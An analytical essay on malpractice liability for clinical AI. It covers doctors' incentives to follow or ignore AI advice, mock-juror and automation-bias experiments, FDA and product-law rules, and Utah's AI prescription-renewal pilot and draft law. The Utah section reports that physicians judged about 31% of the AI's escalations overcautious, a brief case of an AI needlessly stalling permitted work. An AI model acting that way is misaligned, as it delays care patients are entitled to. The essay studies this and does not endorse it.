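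Under this approach, much depends on what the doctor wrote down. Berz cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence because the employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, by contrast, a missing call log did not count against the defendant, who had no duty to keep it. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that stored fewer flags to avoid awkward evidence could therefore end up worse off, at least where the law required it to keep them.

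### When a doctor would rather not ask

A doctor can also avoid a disagreement with the AI by never consulting it. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model this choice. The doctor thinks the standard treatment is right for a patient with probability α, and otherwise a nonstandard one is. The right treatment gives the patient a benefit u and the wrong one a harm h. The nonstandard treatment earns the doctor an extra r, but if it harms the patient she expects to pay l. She gives her own money and liability a weight of θ. Without AI, she prescribes the standard treatment when α is at least

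(1 + θr/(u + h)) / (2 + θl/(u + h)).

If l is exactly twice r, this equals one half, and she picks the treatment more likely to be right, as the patient would want. In principle, lawmakers could therefore set liability to cancel out the fee's influence.

An AI recommendation changes this balance because either side can use it in court. If the doctor chooses the nonstandard treatment and the patient is injured, her expected cost rises to l + l_AI if the AI recommended standard care and falls to l − l_AI if it recommended the nonstandard treatment. Standard care protects her from liability in either case. Consulting the AI imposes a burden c on the patient, perhaps through lost privacy or higher premiums, and may earn the doctor a fee.

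Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, u + h is 100 and c is 2. The nonstandard treatment earns nothing extra, and if it harms the patient the doctor expects to pay 60, or 90 if the AI had advised against it and 30 if the AI had recommended it. With θ equal to 1 for the two self-interested doctors, the model gives these results:

| Doctor | Consults the AI when the standard treatment's chance of being right is | Follows its advice? |
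|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the patient | 22% to 78% | Always |
| Also cares about liability, no fee | 14% to 74% | Always |
| Also cares about liability, fee of 3 per use | Below 6%, or above 12% | Only between 12% and 75% |

When the standard treatment has a 76% chance of being right for a patient, consulting the AI would help the patient slightly, but the unpaid doctor doesn't do it, because acting on a nonstandard recommendation would expose her to a claim. When the chance is 18%, she consults the AI even though the patient gains too little to justify the cost, because she already leans toward the nonstandard treatment and the AI's agreement would halve her exposure.

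A doctor who is paid to use the AI will run it, collect the fee and ignore the answer when she is 97% sure that the nonstandard treatment is right. If she is only 90% sure, she doesn't run it, because the risk of creating evidence against herself outweighs the fee. A more accurate AI makes her more cautious. If it were right 90% of the time, she would stop running it just for the fee once her confidence in the nonstandard treatment fell to about 96%, instead of 94%.

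The paid doctor avoids the AI when she is fairly confident, but not certain, that an unusual treatment is right. The doctor gains most from asking the AI when she is torn between the two treatments. This result is narrower than the popular version, in which doctors avoid AI when they are most uncertain.

Dai and Singh also consider a rule under which the AI's recommendation is itself the standard of care, so that a doctor is liable for harm only if she departed from it. That reduces underuse for some patients and increases it for others, so neither rule is better for everyone. Another option is for insurers to pay for the AI only when the doctor follows it. This reduces consultations made for show, but it also gives doctors a financial reason to agree with the AI.

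A hospital can remove the doctor's choice of whether to use the AI by running it automatically on every case, as it might with a tool that analyzes head scans. The model fits better where the doctor has to open the tool herself, as with many dosing calculators. It also assumes that providing standard care fully protects a doctor from liability, but experiments with mock jurors cast doubt on this.

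### How mock jurors judge a disagreement

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the ovarian cancer example in an experiment. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended 900 mg (standard) or 4,500 mg (nonstandard) and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

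In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay jury and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
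|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it, which fits the legal analysis. By Price and colleagues' reasoning, a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice should be safe, because she gives the standard dose. But participants in 2020 rated her slightly below a doctor who followed the AI's advice and gave an unusual dose, and the later samples rated the two about equally. Using AI only to confirm usual practice may therefore protect doctors less than the legal analysis implies.

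Tacconelli and colleagues regard their US result as a successful replication. The pattern did hold, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Some of the penalty may also reflect hindsight, because every patient came to harm, which meant the AI was always right when the doctor rejected its advice and always wrong when she accepted it.

A group led by Michael Bernstein used radiology cases instead, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The sample was 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some versions involved no AI, some had an AI that also missed the abnormality, and others had an AI that caught it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

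In the brain-bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had caught the bleed, compared with half when the AI had also missed it. Brown University reports that this half fell to a third when participants learned the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI passes as clear that do contain a bleed. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants also judged radiologists who had overruled a correct flag less harshly when they learned the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false alarms.

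The group's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the head-scan case and varied the workflow. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found that he had failed in his duty of care. When he read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 did (53%). With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

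The experiment changed two things at once, because the radiologist who read twice had looked at the scan more often and had also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. A hospital deciding what to pay for would want to know which mattered. A quick first impression might be enough if the benefit came from the independent opinion, while a second look after the AI's result might work just as well if it came from the extra effort.

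None of these participants heard opposing experts or deliberated with other jurors, so we can't infer what a jury would decide from a 53% share of individual votes. Bernstein's cases also cover only missed findings. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may send a healthy patient for a biopsy, and jurors who would approve of a workflow after a missed bleed could judge it more harshly in that case.

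### Designs that protect the doctor, and what they cost

The most direct response is to have the radiologist read each scan first and to lock that reading before the AI's result appears. Without the lock, a lawyer could suggest that the radiologist filled it in afterwards. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC that reading twice takes longer. An extra two minutes on each of the 30,000 scans in the earlier example would add 1,000 hours of radiologists' time a year. At $300 an hour, that is $300,000, the same as the cost of the second human read in that example, which prevented four missed bleeds a year. The jury experiment used the same missed bleed in every scenario, so it did not test whether reading twice would prevent any. A hospital could pay for first readings that radiologists rush through just to have them on record.

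Measuring the tool's error rates takes less time and helps the radiologist decide how far to trust a flag. But the measurements give her less legal protection if the tool is more accurate, because a radiologist who overrules a correct flag is easier to defend when the tool raises many false alarms.

In a third design, the doctor records why she overruled the AI. Berz thinks courts will look for this evidence, but recording it is tedious if the tool raises about 17 false alarms for every missed bleed it catches, as in the comparison with residents. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing also becomes the quickest option. Grayson Baird of Brown, a co-author of the *Nature Health* experiment, told Penn State that radiologists already have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. A hospital could ask for a short reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees. Or it could send only high-risk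 disagreements to a second doctor, which Berz suggests for fields such as cancer and emergency care.

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple model of why agreeing with an AI is tempting. Suppose a doctor who rejects correct advice pays the full loss L, while one who accepts wrong advice shares the loss with the manufacturer and pays 40%. If the AI is right with probability p, disagreeing costs her pL on average and agreeing costs 0.4(1 − p)L. Agreeing is cheaper whenever p is above 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, and a tool with accuracy that low is unlikely to be certified. The doctor could therefore protect herself by always agreeing, even with a tool less accurate than she is.

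One proposed remedy is an AI that explains its reasoning well enough for the doctor to check it, so that she becomes fully responsible for accepting a mistake. Checking each answer then exposes her to less liability than always agreeing only if she is diligent enough. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the calculated threshold for her diligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 if the explanation is perfect and 0.81 if it is half as good.

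Two assumptions may make the remedy look stronger than it is. The model for the unexplained AI leaves out what the doctor can see for herself, such as the scan. In the model for the explained AI, doctors catch a larger share of its errors as it becomes more accurate. They could instead catch a smaller share because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence points elsewhere, since a tool that is nearly always right gives people little practice at catching its mistakes.

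### What doctors say and what they do

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians, most still in specialist training, about a hypothetical AI tool that recommends drug doses. Nine said they would start with the patient's record, check their thinking against a medical algorithm and look at the AI last, which is close to the confirmatory use that Price and colleagues described. Most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, partly because they thought following it might expose them to more liability. These doctors would therefore respond to legal risk by ignoring the AI, whereas Wei and colleagues expect doctors to defer to it. However, the interviews involved no real patient or real flag on the record, and all ten physicians worried that doctors would rely on the AI too much.

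The physicians also disagreed with the lawyers, in a sense, about documentation. One felt "much more comfortable prescribing the medication" after documenting a consultation with a human specialist. Another feared that if he recorded rejecting the AI's advice, he would be asked in court which guidelines he had relied on and how well he knew them. The study had ten participants, some of them recruited through the researchers' contacts, so it can't show how common such worries are.

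*Legal and ethical challenges in integrating AI into clinical practice* analysed 46 requests from doctors to a national medicolegal advice service between March 2023 and February 2025. Liability was one theme, but many requests were about administrative tools, such as software that writes up consultations, rather than diagnosis.

The lawsuits doctors fear have also been slow to appear. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery* (2025), Mansi and Riedl reviewed 31 database entries on US lawsuits and reported harms from 2021 to 2024, and found no malpractice claims. Most of the lawsuits were against insurers and state agencies that had used algorithms to deny or cut care. Mansi and Riedl suggest that there were no malpractice claims because few doctors were using AI for clinical decisions, patients may never learn an AI was involved, and hospitals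 withdraw bad tools when doctors complain. Mello and Guha did find malpractice claims in a wider search that included ordinary software. They told Stanford Law School in *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine* (2024) that patients sue physicians for relying on erroneous output the physicians should have caught.

Fear of lawsuits can change medical practice even when suits are rare. Doctors who practise defensive medicine order tests, make referrals or avoid risky patients mainly to protect themselves. In one survey that Mansi and Riedl cite, 78% of US physicians strongly agreed that relying on clinical judgement instead of diagnostic tests was becoming riskier. But doctors may blame legal risk for tests they would have ordered anyway, so studies of their behaviour are more persuasive than surveys.

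*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, compares patients in the US military health system who could sue for negligent care with those who could not. Active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals could not sue, while their family members treated at the same hospitals could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Using hospital closures that moved patients from one setting to the other, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The evidence, which they called suggestive, points to a real effect, but a much smaller one than doctors' survey answers might lead one to expect.

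More liability can lead to less treatment. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied US births from 1989 to 2001 in *First Do No Harm?* (2008). Some states had limited a rule that let patients collect a whole award from whichever defendant had the most money, often the hospital. This made doctors' liability depend more on their own conduct, and both procedures and complications during labour fell. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduced the pressure on doctors, increased both. By analogy, a rule that made doctors liable for needless follow-up scans as well as missed bleeds might lead to fewer scans, but nobody has tested this with AI.

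Changing the law may not be enough if doctors don't notice. Mansi and Riedl cite research in which doctors misjudged their legal risk and policy changes did little to alter their perceptions. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), Mansi, Karusala and Riedl propose that tools for doctors include information on how accepting or rejecting a recommendation would affect them in a lawsuit. For now, developers would have few court decisions on which to base that information, and a confident warning about the legal risk of rejecting a recommendation could push doctors to accept it.

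## Keeping or removing the clinician who signs off

Before doctors choose how to use an AI tool, its developer has usually decided whether it only makes recommendations for a clinician to approve or acts on its own. The software may be nearly identical in both versions, but the developer's legal position is very different.

### What the sign-off is worth to a developer

Makers of prescription drugs and devices must warn of risks, and in most US states they can do so by warning the doctor instead of the patient. This is called the learned intermediary doctrine, and its rationale is that the doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment. If the developer of a head-scan tool tells radiologists that the tool often misses small bleeds, a patient whose small bleed was missed will struggle to argue that the company should have warned him. The doctrine does not defeat a claim that the design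 was defective, and courts have rarely had to decide whether it covers diagnostic software. A company that removes the clinician has no intermediary to warn and would have to explain the tool's error rates to patients.

A clinician can also keep software outside device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

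- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It had treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, but now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A head-scan tool still fails the first condition, no matter who signs the report. A drug-dosing tool can qualify, which gives its developer a reason to explain how the tool reaches its recommendations and to leave final approval to a doctor. The doctor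 must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but the developer does not have to show that she does.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and an error causes harm. In exchange, developers would have to publish how they tested the system and what instructions govern its behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures. Developers would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. They would also lose it if they sold directly to patients, because no professional would be involved.

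A made-up example shows how these advantages could affect the quality of review. Suppose a company's software handles 100,000 prescription requests a year and makes 20 harmful errors, each costing a patient $500,000. The company pays doctors $300 an hour to check its output. A 12-second check catches two of the errors, and a one-minute check catches 12.

| Check | Errors left | Patients' losses | Cost of checking | Company's total if it pays every loss | Company's total if it pays 5% of losses |
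|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 18 | $9.0m | $0.1m | $9.1m | $0.55m |
| One minute | 8 | $4.0m | $0.5m | $4.5m | $0.70m |

With no check, the company would face the full $10 million. If a signature shifts 95% of the losses to the doctors, the 12-second check is the cheapest design for the company, although it leaves patients $5 million worse off than the one-minute check. The company prefers the shorter check whenever it bears less than 8% of losses.

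The doctors might refuse to sign on those terms or demand far more than $300 an hour if they understood the risk. The company's liability also depends on how it hires them. It would be vicariously liable for the negligence of employees, but usually not for that of independent contractors.

### The person nearest the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

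Lawton and colleagues apply a similar idea to financial liability in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A patient will often find it easier to sue the clinician than to prove that the software was defective. The clinician may then absorb liability for a system she cannot inspect, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip.

Neither argument shows that blaming the reviewer is always unfair. If she had a good chance of catching the error and didn't look, she is partly responsible for the injury, and making her liable gives her a reason to look next time. The case against blaming her is much stronger if even careful reviewers tend to miss the errors.

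### How often reviewers catch the errors

Clinicians miss many AI errors in experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

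Explaining an AI's prediction to clinicians may not help them much. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy fell by nine points instead of 11, which was too small a difference to count as an improvement. This result casts some doubt on the theory behind the FDA exemption, although the exemption does not cover software that analyses X-rays.

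Training is another common remedy. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors.

These experiments used planted errors and no real patients. A good tool errs less often than the ones in the studies, so clinicians have fewer mistakes to catch but may also be less vigilant. The figures also measure different things. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That is a share of their errors, so we cannot tell from it whether they made more errors than they would have alone.

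There is good evidence that review can work under better conditions, though it comes from people checking other people's decisions rather than an AI's. In 1999, Lucian Leape and colleagues reported that preventable injuries from drug orders fell by two thirds, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days, when a senior pharmacist joined the doctors' morning rounds in an intensive care unit. The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations about orders. The pharmacist heard the discussion of each patient, could raise a problem while the doctor was still choosing the drug, and had enough standing for the doctor to listen.

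A doctor who sees only an AI's summary and an "approve" button has none of those advantages. To give her something comparable, a developer would have to show her the underlying record, allow time to read it, and let her refuse without losing pay or falling behind a quota. It could also test whether she catches errors by adding known ones to her queue, as long as it removed them before they reached a pharmacy. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray queue. A developer that mainly wanted the doctor's signature would have no reason to run such a test, since a bad result would be evidence against it.

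### Buying review that the buyer cannot see

A hospital that pays an outside company for human review can see that someone approved each case, but not whether that person could have spotted a mistake. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it and stay alert to automation bias. Bauer points out that a regulator can check that a company assigned and trained someone, but that this is poor evidence that the person can do these things.

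In a model published in September 2026, Bauer considers whether a contract could provide better evidence. The review company promises to pay the client a sum L if its oversight fails. A company with capable reviewers expects to pay rarely, so it can afford to promise more than one whose reviewers approve without checking. If L is large enough, clients can tell the two companies apart. But courts may refuse to enforce a promised sum that exceeds the actual loss, which lawyers call a penalty.

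Let v be the value at stake and θ the probability that the client can prove a failure when one occurs. The promise works if it meets three conditions:

- L is at least v/θ, so that the client is made whole on average despite the failures it cannot prove.
- L is no more than the money the company can actually reach, including insurance.
- L is no more than mv, where m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

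Suppose $100,000 is at stake and the client could normally prove 80% of failures. If the reviewers rely on the same underlying AI model as the system they check, both may make the same mistake and nobody would notice. If this reduces θ, the share of failures the client can prove, to 60%, the promise must be at least $167,000. A court that enforces the promise only up to the actual loss would cut it to $100,000, and it would no longer distinguish good reviewers from bad ones.

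The unusual part of the model is that m depends on what people expect it to be. Since a 2015 decision of the UK Supreme Court, English courts have enforced sums above the loss when they protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that courts would recognise effective human oversight as such an interest only where the market already rewards it. The market rewards it only if clients expect courts to enforce large promises. In symbols, the multiple that courts enforce is

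1 + λF(the smaller of ℓ and m),

where m is now the multiple the market expects. F is the share of cases in which a promise of that size works, ℓ is the company's reachable money as a multiple of v, and λ is the most that courts will add to the actual loss.

Suppose λ = 3 and companies have plenty of money. If everyone expects a multiple of 4 and every case works at that level, courts enforce 4 and the expectation is correct. If people expect 1.5 and only 10% of cases work at that level, courts enforce 1.3. Expectations then fall, fewer cases work, and the multiple falls to 1 and stays there. Bauer puts the tipping point for England at 1.77. When insurers exclude AI losses, ℓ falls. If the exclusion is deep enough and lasts long enough, it can push the market past the tipping point, and restoring the insurance does not bring the higher multiple back.

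A computer has checked the core of the proof, but the result still depends on how courts behave. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and chose the numbers to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data. Companies can also avoid much of the problem by drafting the payment as part of the bargain rather than as a sanction for breach. Bauer classes the US as enforcing no more than compensation, so a hospital there could not rely on a large penalty clause to prove that reviewers were doing their job, and would do better to measure their work directly.

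### A developer that answers for its own diagnosis

In 2018 the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. If the images are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

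The system screens only for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss need a specialist instead. In the trial that supported the authorisation, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

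The developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. A clinician's sign-off would add little. Clinics buy the system because their own staff can't read retinal images, and few family doctors would agree to take responsibility for results they couldn't judge.

The cost of the promise is also fairly easy to estimate, because the trial measured the miss rate in a defined group and a patient whose disease the system misses should be tested again in a year. The promise covers only use "as intended", so the clinic remains responsible for testing the wrong patient or failing to arrange a referral. The promise also gives the developer a reason to make the software reject blurred photographs, since the developer would be liable for errors on photographs the software accepted.

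### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic began with a sign-off that it plans to remove in stages. Its terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. The company may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose. A renewal works like this:

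1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national network with prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It approves the renewal under clinical guidelines or passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

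The list has about 190 drugs, according to a May memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). It includes common treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin even though the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to it.

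The office also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the software would ask about bleeding, interacting medicines and planned procedures, and would refer any "yes" to a physician. The patient would see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office reports that it has completely removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, which treats headaches.

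| Phase | Which renewals | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 in each medication group | Every one, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every one, afterwards |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5–10% each month, afterwards |

The original agreement set the threshold at 250 patients across all drugs. The office later changed this to 250 prescriptions within each medication group, so experience with a common cholesterol drug no longer counts towards unsupervised renewals of a blood thinner in another group. The state must also approve the move to phase 2. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November 2026.

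In its application, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits, but that figure does not cover renewals. The state's results from the first five months show lower agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overcautious.

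Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and a physician would want more information for about 65 of them. If nothing improved before phase 3, a 5–10% sample would catch three to six of those 65, after the patients had received their medication. However, a physician's wanting more information doesn't show that a patient was harmed. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it analysed as minor to moderate at worst. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

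Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so both the AI and the physicians could miss a symptom it never asked about. In slides presented to its medical board, the State of Utah said clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about routine disagreements, but two doctors reading the same incomplete summary may agree because both lack the same information. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

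The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was live. In April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend it immediately, arguing that a clinician must reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions at each renewal, and that patients could otherwise spend months or years on outdated treatment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This answered the objection to phase 1, but the board was also worried about what would come after it.

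The office gave a fuller answer in its May memorandum. Doctors in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so without Doctronic some patients may run out of medicine. But the office also conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It recommended that the company encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment.

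### Who pays if a renewal goes wrong

The agreement protects Doctronic from state enforcement for practising without a licence, but patients can still sue. When the pilot began, the company's terms of service included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing that clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now prohibits broad disclaimers and requires participating companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. The original agreement had required only adequate "financial resources".

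Every renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician. In phase 1, that physician or a colleague has reviewed the case. In phase 3, at least 90% of renewals would go out under the name of a physician who had probably never seen them. The state has promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but it cannot promise that patients won't sue them. The office describes this arrangement as having an accountable practitioner behind every order. It comes close to Elish's crumple zone, because the physician's name stays on the order even when the review has been dropped. If the physician is an employee, Doctronic may bear the loss through vicarious liability. The agreement also allows contractors, for whom that outcome is less certain.

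Liability seems to explain less of the narrow scope than regulation does. The agreement bars Doctronic from renewing any drug not on the list, and the state removed drugs the company had been willing to include. Doctronic had itself proposed a limited service, but its terms at the time denied malpractice liability, so fear of damages was probably not the main reason. It described renewals as a good match for what its software could already do, and perhaps also as an easier case to put to a regulator. Its insurer may also have insisted on limits, but the policy is not public.

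The FDA authorised LumineticsCore for a particular disease, population and use, and each extension needs new evidence. Liability probably has less effect on those limits than on whether the developer will take responsibility for the product's errors within them. Digital Diagnostics, the developer, could promise to do so because it knew roughly how often the system would be wrong.

Other Utah pilots support the same conclusion. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the state approved three more in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Nolla Health, one of the state's newer participants, is allowed to treat mild acne in adults with creams and gels. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and physicians and the AI must agree at least 95% of the time before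 the company can apply for lighter review. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that threshold, although its own published agreement doesn't set one. Utah says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Patients can sue under all of these agreements, so the pilots' differences in scope mostly reflect what the state would permit and what each company asked for.

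### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft legislation for the 2027 session that would tie liability to the quality of the review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI:

| Class | What the system does | Where it may operate | Who answers for a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
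| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, and a licensed provider decides | Anywhere in the state | The clinician, if she should have caught the error; the hospital and developer for their own failings |
| Directive | Acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action | Only in a supervised state pilot | Whoever controls the system, as a healthcare provider |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only in a supervised state pilot | Whoever controls the system, as a healthcare provider |

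Review is meaningful if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches him, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements do not count:

- spot checks on a sample of cases
- review that takes place only once the patient has received the result
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- a default under which the result takes effect if the clinician does nothing
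- review by a clinician whose caseload, time or information does not allow her to judge each case

Doctronic's phase 1 could qualify as assistive, but its second and third phases could not, because physicians would review its work only afterwards or only in a sample. In those phases, Doctronic would be open to malpractice claims as a provider, and no pilot agreement could waive them. The 12-second check in the earlier example would probably not qualify as assistive use either, so the company in that example could no longer use it to avoid most of the losses. It would have to pay for proper review or accept liability for the system.

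Those who control a system include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to deploy, configure or disable it. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This helps the patient if the developer is a start-up with little money, and it gives everyone else involved a reason to check the developer's insurance. A hospital that configures a system might count as a controller, which could make it reluctant to adjust settings even when its patients would benefit.

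The draft is more protective of clinicians. Using AI, or declining to use it, would not in itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not cover the hospital or the developer, who could still be liable for how they selected, configured or monitored the tool.

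This gives clinicians a reason to prefer tools that show them less, because they can more easily argue that they could not have detected a mistake. The FDA exemption encourages developers to show the basis for each recommendation, and a tool that showed too little would fail Utah's test of meaningful review. Even so, a hospital choosing between two tools might find its doctors more comfortable with the one that gave them less to check.

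The draft would also require hospitals to record, for each tool, the version in use, its class, the patients it covers, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it, and who is responsible when it fails. Hospitals would have to obtain information about how each tool was built and how it performs. A federal rule that takes effect on 28 December ends the requirement for certified health record systems to disclose this information for predictive tools.

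The office describes the text as "not set in stone". The hardest standard to apply may be the one for an overloaded reviewer. The draft gives no maximum number of cases an hour. A company could log how long each doctor spent on a case and how often she changed the result, but these records wouldn't show whether a doctor who approves 98% of renewals in 20 seconds each is careless or the system is very good. To find out, someone would have to check the renewals she approved for errors she missed.

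## When the developer is liable under product law

Utah's draft would treat the developer of an autonomous system as a healthcare provider. Under most existing law, a patient who wants the developer to pay must instead prove that its product was defective. Whether the patient can prove this depends partly on the developer's choices, such as where it set the alert threshold, which records it kept and when it last updated the model.

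### One fault and three kinds of defect

Suppose the head-scan tool works well on most CT scanners but misses many bleeds on images from one make, scanner B. US courts recognise three kinds of product defect, as Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

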